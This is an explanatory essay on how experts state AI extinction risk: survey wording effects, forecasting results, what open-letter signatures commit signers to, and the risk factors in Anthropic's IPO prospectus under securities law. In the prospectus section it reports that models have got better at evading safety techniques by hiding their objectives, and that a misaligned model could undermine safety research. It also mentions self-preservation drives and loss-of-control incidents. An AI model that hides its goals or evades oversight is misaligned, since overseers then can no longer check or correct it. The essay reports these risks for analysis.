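$$(1-h)^{10} = 0.90, \qquad h = 1 - 0.90^{1/10} \approx 0.0105,$$

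or about 1.05 per cent a year. The same sum for 10 per cent over thirty years, the bottom of Hinton's range for extinction, gives 0.35 per cent a year. Hubinger's minimum is thus three times as high as Hinton's, and if his rate continued for thirty years the total would come to 27 per cent.

The constant rate is a simplification, and Christiano, for one, doesn't assume it. His September figures were 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, which implies nearly 6 per cent in each of the second and third years. Anyone who thinks the danger comes from more capable systems should expect the yearly risk to rise, at least until someone learns to control them.

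A condition makes as much difference as a date. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anybody builds superintelligence this century, and a 20 per cent chance of disaster if they do. Ignoring disasters from weaker AI, the overall chance is

$$0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.10.$$

This person could truthfully tell one journalist "20 per cent" and another "10 per cent".

The overall figure also doesn't show how the speaker would respond to news. Imagine a second person who also says 10 per cent, but because she thinks superintelligence would certainly be disastrous and has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If a breakthrough persuades both people that superintelligence is now 90 per cent likely, the first should move to 18 per cent and the second to 90. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk further, into four component probabilities, which at least shows where people disagree.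 But it calls estimating them "a daunting task" and offers only rough guesses chosen to match what experts already say.

### What surveys of experts have found

Journalists tend to quote the people with striking numbers, so a survey ought to give a fairer picture of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey sent to researchers who had published at six leading venues, of whom 2,778 took part. The answers are now three years old, a long time in AI, but the survey is still very useful for showing how much the wording matters. Each respondent asked specifically about extinction saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

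| What AI might cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as in the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all the ways combined, yet the group asked about it gave a median twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI in general. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The means are also two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers, so a reporter can cite either "5 per cent" or "16 per cent" for the same question.

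Wording also changed the dates researchers gave. Some had to name the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others had to give probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less. But people may often say "5 per cent" when they can't rule something out and haven't thought about whether they mean one in twenty or one in a thousand.

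Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and the results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical, and AI had also improved since the earlier survey. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put the chance of extinction alone below 10 per cent.

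Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concluded that for most it wasn't the existential threat. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

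### Do good forecasters give lower numbers?

AI researchers are not experts in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to compare them with people who are. In its 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) forecast a range of threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert 3 per cent. Individual answers differed far more, ranging from about one in a million to 37 per cent even after excluding the seven people who answered zero and the most extreme 5 per cent at each end.

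The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts were closer on that question, but across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy also had almost no connection with how dangerous they thought AI was, so three years of results are apparently little help in judging who is right about the risk of extinction by 2100.

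The Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel better questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel was asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Panel members were also asked to suppose that progress up to 2030 is either slow, so that AI is only a capable assistant, or rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. With slow progress, the median expert gave 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 5 and 10 per cent.

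These numbers come with a stated event, date and condition, so a reader can tell what they mean. The 10 per cent is a much milder warning than Hubinger's similar figure, because it covers seven decades instead of one, assumes very rapid progress, and includes disasters that nine-tenths of humanity would survive. The panel's median expert also gave a 62 per cent chance by 2050 to a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

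Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why the estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 completed his survey. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that people can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Hinton's argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control, or knew only the name. The least worried respondents knew the least about it.

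Field suggests that better explanations of the basic ideas would help. He may be right, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so his survey can't show that knowledge causes the worry. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Still, 77 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought other people overstate them.

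Newer surveys ask about policy rather than probabilities. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that only 35 per cent favoured slower progress, but they asked what pace would make people most optimistic, and that wording may explain part of the difference.

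### Is a number better than a word?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability deserves trust if it is based on a record of similar cases, like an insurer's, or on a well-tested theory, like an astronomer's forecast of an asteroid's path. They say estimates of extinction by AI have neither basis and so depend on personal judgement, which looks like measurement when it is expressed as a number.

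They also argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't show that these estimates are reliable, because exaggerating rare dangers barely affects the usual scores for forecasts. One common method squares the error, so someone who gives 1 per cent to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.0001 points, and someone who gives 0.01 per cent loses 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, even though the first forecaster thought the event a hundred times more likely.

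This is a strong objection to treating p(doom) as a finding. The theory is missing, at least for recursive self-improvement, the most feared route to disaster. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that "we do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes". False precision is also easy to find. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99 per cent in Field's paper, 99.9 in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and 99.99 in Axios. These figures look similar, but the first implies a chance of survival a hundred times greater than the last.

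Numbers rest on gut feeling, but that is a weak reason to go back to words, which rest on the same gut feeling and make it harder to notice when two people disagree. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. That could mean 1 per cent or 30, and if he had not added figures, nobody could tell whether he agreed with Hubinger. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has said that he is optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that people will rally as the danger grows, which makes the remark coherent, but listeners still have to guess how large he thinks the risk is.

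A range is often the best compromise. In a broadcast interview quoted by Fortune, Hinton said that the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1 per cent and less than 99, and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. LeCun and many of the superforecasters disagree and put the risk below 1 per cent. But such a wide range avoids false precision, and a government may need to know only its lower end.

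### Does a small chance justify drastic action?

People routinely act on small probabilities. Homeowners insure against a fire that will almost certainly not happen this year, because an affordable premium protects them from a ruinous loss. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths on average. By the same calculation, a measure that cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save 8 million lives, more than most health programmes could save.

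The measure may cost lives too, so the size of the probability still matters. Suppose that delaying AI for a year would cost 10 million lives, because cures would come a year later, and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance of extinction, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

$$p \times 0.1 \times 8\ \text{billion} > 10\ \text{million},$$

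that is, when *p* is more than 1.25 per cent. Hubinger should favour the delay, and so should the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, at 0.38 per cent, should oppose it. None of them needs to know whether the true figure is 10 per cent or 20, only whether it is above the threshold.

Some people who have to make such decisions already think in thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts for its *AI and the Future of National Security*. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent felt the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They answered before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

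Critics reply that this reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice to avert a danger that almost certainly isn't real. Many philosophers who worry about extinction also count the people who would otherwise have lived in the future. If there would be 8 trillion of them, a thousand times today's population, the threshold in the example falls to about one in 80,000, and with more future people it soon becomes too small for anyone to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the argument to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward is worth a lifetime of piety. Pascal's argument works equally well for any other god who promises an infinite reward. Similarly, the reasoning about AI can also be used against a slowdown, because there is some small chance that slowing down leads to extinction, perhaps because a dictatorship builds superintelligence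 first or because nobody has the AI that would have stopped a plague.

The objection is decisive against anyone who multiplies a one-in-a-billion chance by trillions of unborn people and looks at only one side. It has little force against Hubinger, because ten per cent within a decade isn't a tiny probability and the people at risk are already alive. He can make his case with the same arithmetic that regulators use for aircraft and reactors, although they can count crashes and he has only his judgement for the 10 per cent. The survey median of 5 per cent is an even less reliable basis for that arithmetic. If many respondents meant only that they couldn't rule extinction out, multiplying their answer by 8 billion people gives 400 million expected deaths, a figure that rests on little more than their uncertainty.

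## What does a signature on an open letter commit the signer to?

Evan Hubinger chose his own words and number when he gave the odds of extinction, but people who sign an open letter accept wording that somebody else wrote and that has to suit every signer. Four joint texts about AI, published between 2023 and 2026, show how much this affects what a signature means.

### What the four texts ask for

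The longest letter, at nearly 600 words, is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Its signers ask all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and ask governments to impose a moratorium if the labs won't. They want the labs to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and they also call for new regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They state as fact that the labs are in an "out-of-control race", but they don't use the word "extinction", and they put their worst fears as questions, such as whether we should develop minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A signer can answer no to that question without thinking such minds at all likely.

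Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers first learned of it when they were asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute acknowledges there that not all the signers agree with the letter "a hundred percent", and that pranksters had added the names of some people who never signed. The genuine early signers included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, Fortune (2023) reported. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

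All three signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement two months later. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An honest signer has to believe that AI poses some risk of extinction and that people can reduce it. The statement doesn't say how large the risk is, when it might arrive or what anyone should do about it.

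The Center for AI Safety deliberately left remedies out of its *Statement on AI Risk*. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that they hadn't wanted a menu of 30 possible interventions, because "it dilutes the message". In the preamble, the organisers explain that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many were worried. Common knowledge means that the worried experts know about one another, and know that the others know. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

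The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology among the signers, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. Its headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had agreed that both dangers were priorities, but not that they were similar in size.

The 30-word Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 goes much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with religious leaders and politicians from both left and right among them.

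Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 petition by AI lab employees, is 157 words long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers see "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They don't describe the tools or say when anyone should use them.

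Dario Amodei signed the petition, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis don't appear among the named signers, though OpenAI endorsed it as a company. Mowshowitz noticed hardly any signers from Elon Musk's xAI.

| Text | Words | What signers say about the danger | What they ask for | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who signed |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
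| Pause letter (March 2023) | Nearly 600 | AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity" | A halt of at least six months in training the most powerful models | None |
| Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | 22 | There is a risk of extinction | That the world make it a priority | All three |
| Superintelligence Statement (October 2025) | 30 | Nothing directly | A ban until two conditions hold | None at its launch |
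| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | 157 | There is "a real risk" of losing understanding or control | Tools for a slowdown that may never happen | Amodei |

### How people with different estimates can sign the same sentence

If five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0.5, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent, two of them can honestly sign a letter stating that the chance is at least 20 per cent, and a reader learns a good deal about both signers' views. Four can sign if the letter's figure is 1 per cent, but the reader then learns only that none of them puts the chance below that.

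All five might sign a sentence with "should be a global priority", because each decides how much risk makes something a priority. The researcher who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent may think a 1 in 200 chance of everyone dying deserves attention. He can also rank pandemics higher, since "a global priority" needn't be the top one.

By contrast, someone can endorse "may need the option" without thinking that society needs more time, as long as they think it might one day want to be able to get some. People who see signs of danger now and people who think disaster is unlikely can therefore both sign. Mowshowitz identifies other choices that widened support: the drafters separated preparing to act from acting, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "slowdown", and didn't spell out the threat to humanity's existence.

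In principle, a weaker text can attract more signers and will reveal less about each of them. Yet the call for a ban, the boldest request of the three, has the most signatures, with 134,015 on the Future of Life Institute's website against 31,810 for the pause letter. Pacing the Frontier had 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison, but only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it, whereas anyone could sign the other two.

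Following the same people from one text to the next gives a fairer comparison. The three lab heads all declined to support a pause but agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority. Amodei later signed a request for tools, though he had not signed the earlier call for a ban. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the 2023 statement put more stress on existential risk than the pause letter did but called for no restrictions. Company leaders apparently decide whether to sign based more on the request than on the size of the danger. Three people are a small sample, though, and by 2026 Amodei had also changed his mind about the danger.

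A signer can also support a strong policy without accepting a strong claim about risk. Someone might support a ban on superintelligence because she fears for her job, objects on religious grounds, or thinks superintelligence is impossible and so sees nothing to lose by banning it. The 134,015 signatures are therefore good evidence that many people want a ban, but rather poor evidence that they expect extinction.

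### What signers of the pause letter feared

Reporters tended to treat the pause letter's signers as one group, united by fear of an AI apocalypse. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of them why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 people: the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, some through written questionnaires, and spoke with 21 signers, including retired academics, working researchers, law professors and chief executives, on five continents.

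Almost none of the signers the students heard from had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The students write, "Nor did a large majority" of these signers "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. They give no count, and the sentence could strictly mean only that those who did envision it fell short of a large majority. But they also write that "a few" shared the letter's existential focus while many were far more preoccupied with present problems, so most probably didn't share the fear of extinction.

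Nearly all of them worried that developers didn't understand what they were building. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), complained that a civil engineer designing a new kind of bridge wouldn't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". Others feared convincing falsehoods, people's attachment to chatbots, fraud with cloned voices, or a few companies becoming more powerful than most countries. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, was angry about how technology companies' screeners of disturbing material are paid and treated. Most mentioned lost jobs, and very few mentioned the environment.

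James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was among the minority of signers who feared extinction. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the same letter, although he said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that he "disagreed with almost every line". Their signatures don't show this difference in views.

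Vardi signed anyway because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but that its famous signers would give it public impact. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Many signers hoped to get regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The only view they all shared was that AI was moving too fast.

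The study is small, and the students admit that their sample is biased. Three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't contribute, and those with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to explain them. The study shows that someone could sign the pause letter without fearing extinction, but not what share of the signers had that fear.

Vardi's choice made sense if he wanted to draw attention to AI. But readers of the letter couldn't see his objections, so his name lent authority to lines he rejected. The programmer Robert O'Callahan avoided this problem by explaining his reasons in a one-page post, *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (O'Callahan, 2023). He writes that he agrees with what the letter says. He takes extinction seriously but doubts that it is guaranteed, and he thinks mass unemployment and similar upheavals would be sufficient reason on their own to slow down. He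 didn't expect the pause to happen either.

### What signers of Pacing the Frontier added

Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* could attach a public comment. A copy of the list posted on GitHub on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signers, of whom 70 left comments and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers and OpenAI 330.

The comments range about as widely as the students' interviews. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought "the most likely outcomes are good" but that the chance of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think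 the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta who also signed the 2023 extinction statement, wrote that deliberate pacing was "potentially extreme" and that "we may never need it".

They also disagreed about what governments should do. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, and distrusted any government with technology this powerful. Dylan Moore, who works on robots at OpenAI, didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors carried on. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, feared that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in too few hands. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the effort but wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing would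 mean.

Only about five of the 70 comments directly mention human extinction or survival, although several more mention catastrophe or a loss of control. The other signers may also have been afraid. Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both signed in July without leaving a comment. Within two months, Coxon had resigned in protest and Hubinger had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Nobody could have learned this from their signatures, which look the same as Hadfield's.

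Commenters are also a self-selected 6 per cent of the signers, and some wrote for effect. One anonymous Anthropic employee claimed that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would advance itself past human control "in two years or four", but Hadfield and Kratzer were evidently not part of that debate.

The signers' views vary, so it is hard to generalise about what they want. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The letter itself calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought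 that an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Axios overstated the agreement when it described a "chilling consensus" that AI may soon have to slow down, since the signers agreed only that someone should build the means to slow it down.

### Why some people who mostly agree don't sign

Some supporters of a pause refused to sign the pause letter because they disagreed with other parts of it. One objected to the passage asking labs and independent experts to use the pause to write protocols that would make AI "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", because he didn't believe any such protocols existed. If he had signed, and the labs had paused and announced rules they called good enough, he might have wanted to protest that nobody knew how to write adequate ones. People could then fairly ask why he had signed a letter implying that experts could do it in six months, and they might not trust his public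 statements again.

Another reader replied that the letter asks for *at least* six months, so a signer who expects the protocols to take decades can treat it as a call for an indefinite pause. The objector accepted this, and it is a fair reading, but it doesn't fully resolve the difficulty. Most people will remember "six months", and the passage still implies that experts can eventually write such protocols.

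He also had objections that the reply didn't address. He distrusted governments to run a moratorium well, and he disliked the suggestion that the trouble with technology leaders is that nobody elected them. He would have signed a shorter letter that asked only for the pause. Vardi faced the same kind of choice and signed, treating his signature as a vote for the letter's general direction. The objector thought signing would mean promising that he could defend each sentence. Neither view is wrong, but readers can't tell from the list of names which one a signer held.

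The shortest text commits its signers to very little, and the same is partly true of Pacing the Frontier. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be fatal, criticised that petition clause by clause in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints. Soares, an outsider who wasn't being asked to sign, was glad the petition existed but thought it "a far cry from real candor". He compared its opening, that a better future "is not guaranteed", to engineers telling the public that a bridge in danger of collapse could make for better commutes.

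Soares most sharply criticizes the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers are meant to think of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, while many signers mean machines that outcompete humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the petition, agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defends it. Soares would have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also prefers that wording, but accepts the weaker one because a lot of people would not have signed a petition that included the word "stop".

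Most employees of the labs didn't sign. By the evening of 28 July, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. The staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn. The petition had only just come out, and some people may not have signed because they were busy or worried about their careers, so these figures don't show that nine in ten people at Anthropic disagreed with it.

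### A coalition, or agreement on paper?

Defenders of vague wording say it lets people find out how many others share their concern. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote in his comment on the petition that coordination becomes possible once people in the United States, China and the labs all see that the others also think "we need to slow this down". The 2023 extinction statement used this strategy, and it seems to have worked, since researchers now discuss extinction openly. But signers can learn from a joint text only that the others agree with what it says. Klingner couldn't learn from Pacing the Frontier that the other signers think AI must slow down, because they hadn't agreed to that.

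People can work together without knowing what the others believe. Song and Clyde both want somebody to develop ways to check what each lab is doing, though Song thinks these may never be necessary and Clyde thinks they are needed very soon. They agree on this request, and a government could act on it without settling who is right about extinction. Their agreement becomes merely nominal when somebody cites the signatures as proof of something the signers didn't say, as the Center for AI Safety did in its headline about nuclear war.

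Readers of Mowshowitz's blog disagreed about whether open letters achieve anything. One argued that an employees' letter works when it puts pressure on their managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but that a letter aimed at the US government would fail. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that officials know they can't judge what is important in AI, and that a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Both views have some merit. The pause letter did not lead to a pause, but it did draw attention, which most of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec heard from had wanted more than a pause.

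The coalition behind Pacing the Frontier will face a harder test if the tools ever exist, because someone will then have to propose a specific speed limit and a start date. Clyde would presumably welcome a limit soon, Hadfield would want evidence that the pace had become dangerous, and Moore would first ask whether China had agreed.

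## How does the warning change when it is made to investors under securities law?

On 26 October 2026, Dario Amodei signed Anthropic's registration statement, a document an American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced the filing in a short notice that named the stock exchange and ticker symbol but didn't mention danger. The warnings about AI are in the prospectus, the part of the filing meant for buyers of the shares, who can sue if it misleads them. These warnings therefore carry legal liability, whereas signers of an open letter risk little more than embarrassment if its wording turns out to be wrong.

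### Why companies list their dangers

A risk factor is a danger to an investment that a company must disclose in its prospectus. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky" and to explain how each one affects the company or the shares. It discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must also include a summary of no more than two pages.

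A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when an event may never happen, courts should weigh how likely it is against how large it would be. A small chance of an enormous loss can therefore be material, for much the same reason that a 1 per cent chance of extinction is worth acting on.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, though its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the statement with reasonable care. A buyer has no claim merely because the company warned of a danger that never occurred. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list any danger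 they can think of. They write "could" and "may" instead of "will" to avoid making a forecast that might turn out wrong.

### How far does a caution protect the company?

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a company from most private lawsuits over a prediction if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, so Anthropic couldn't rely on the safe harbour for its prospectus.

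It could still use an older defence developed by judges, called "bespeaks caution". In the best-known case, which a federal appeals court decided in 1993, people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sued because its prospectus had predicted that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. They lost because the prospectus had also explained in detail why it might not. The judges added that a vague, all-purpose disclaimer would not have been enough.

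The defence covers only predictions. If a prospectus misstates something that has already happened, no warning about the future will excuse it. A company selling shares for the first time therefore has a strong reason to describe its risks specifically and report past problems accurately.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. She gives 38 pages out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which now also owns Elon Musk's AI business. The contents page of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms the figure of 38. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives word counts for several companies' risk factors.

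| Company | Words of risk factors |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which hardly anyone considers a threat to humanity's survival, so the length of a risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, made a similar point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noting that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list may also have grown late in the process. In September, TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) described an earlier draft, seen by Reuters, with about 80 pages of risks.

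The sentence that attracted the most attention takes up 61 of the 69,800 words. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and operate it without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures", particularly if someone misuses it or lets it act with a high degree of autonomy.

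"Could" and "if" limit the claim in the usual way, and "sufficiently advanced" leaves open whether any present system qualifies. The opening words weaken it most because, strictly speaking, Anthropic asserts only that people have raised concerns, which would be true even if the concerns were unfounded. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, the blogger who reprinted the employees' petition, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot".

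He is right about the sentence, but it is more alarming when read with other parts of the filing. Its main condition is a lack of appropriate safeguards, and Anthropic concedes elsewhere that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. Another condition is a high degree of autonomy, and Anthropic writes that AI systems are becoming more autonomous. The company could reply that today's safeguards are meant for today's models, and that "sufficiently advanced" models would get better ones. That depends on safety work keeping up, and Anthropic warns in the filing that it might not.

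Mills quotes that warning. Anthropic's models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures for them. Several other risk factors explain how this could happen:

- Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.
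- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives. As Nolan reports, Anthropic says its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".
- A flaw in one model could pass into its successors and compound. This is quoted in Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, along with an admission that the company may not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred".

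These risk factors are much more informative than the famous sentence because each describes a way for things to go wrong that somebody could look into. Another such risk factor concerns insurance. Nolan quotes Anthropic as warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Home insurance works because houses seldom all burn down at once, but Anthropic is telling investors that one AI accident might cost more than all insurers together could pay.

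### When "could" means "already has"

A true warning can still be misleading. If a man's dog bit two visitors yesterday and he tells a guest only "My dog could bite you," he has left out what the guest most needs to know. Courts apply the same idea to the risk factors in a company's disclosures, which may mislead investors if they describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are the leading examples. In March 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that such problems could damage its business, and it told them in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. The court revived a shareholders' lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled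 for $350 million.

Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could improperly obtain or use its users' data. It already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. When investors sued, Facebook argued that the risk was still hypothetical because the misuse hadn't yet hurt its business. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and let that part of the case proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands.

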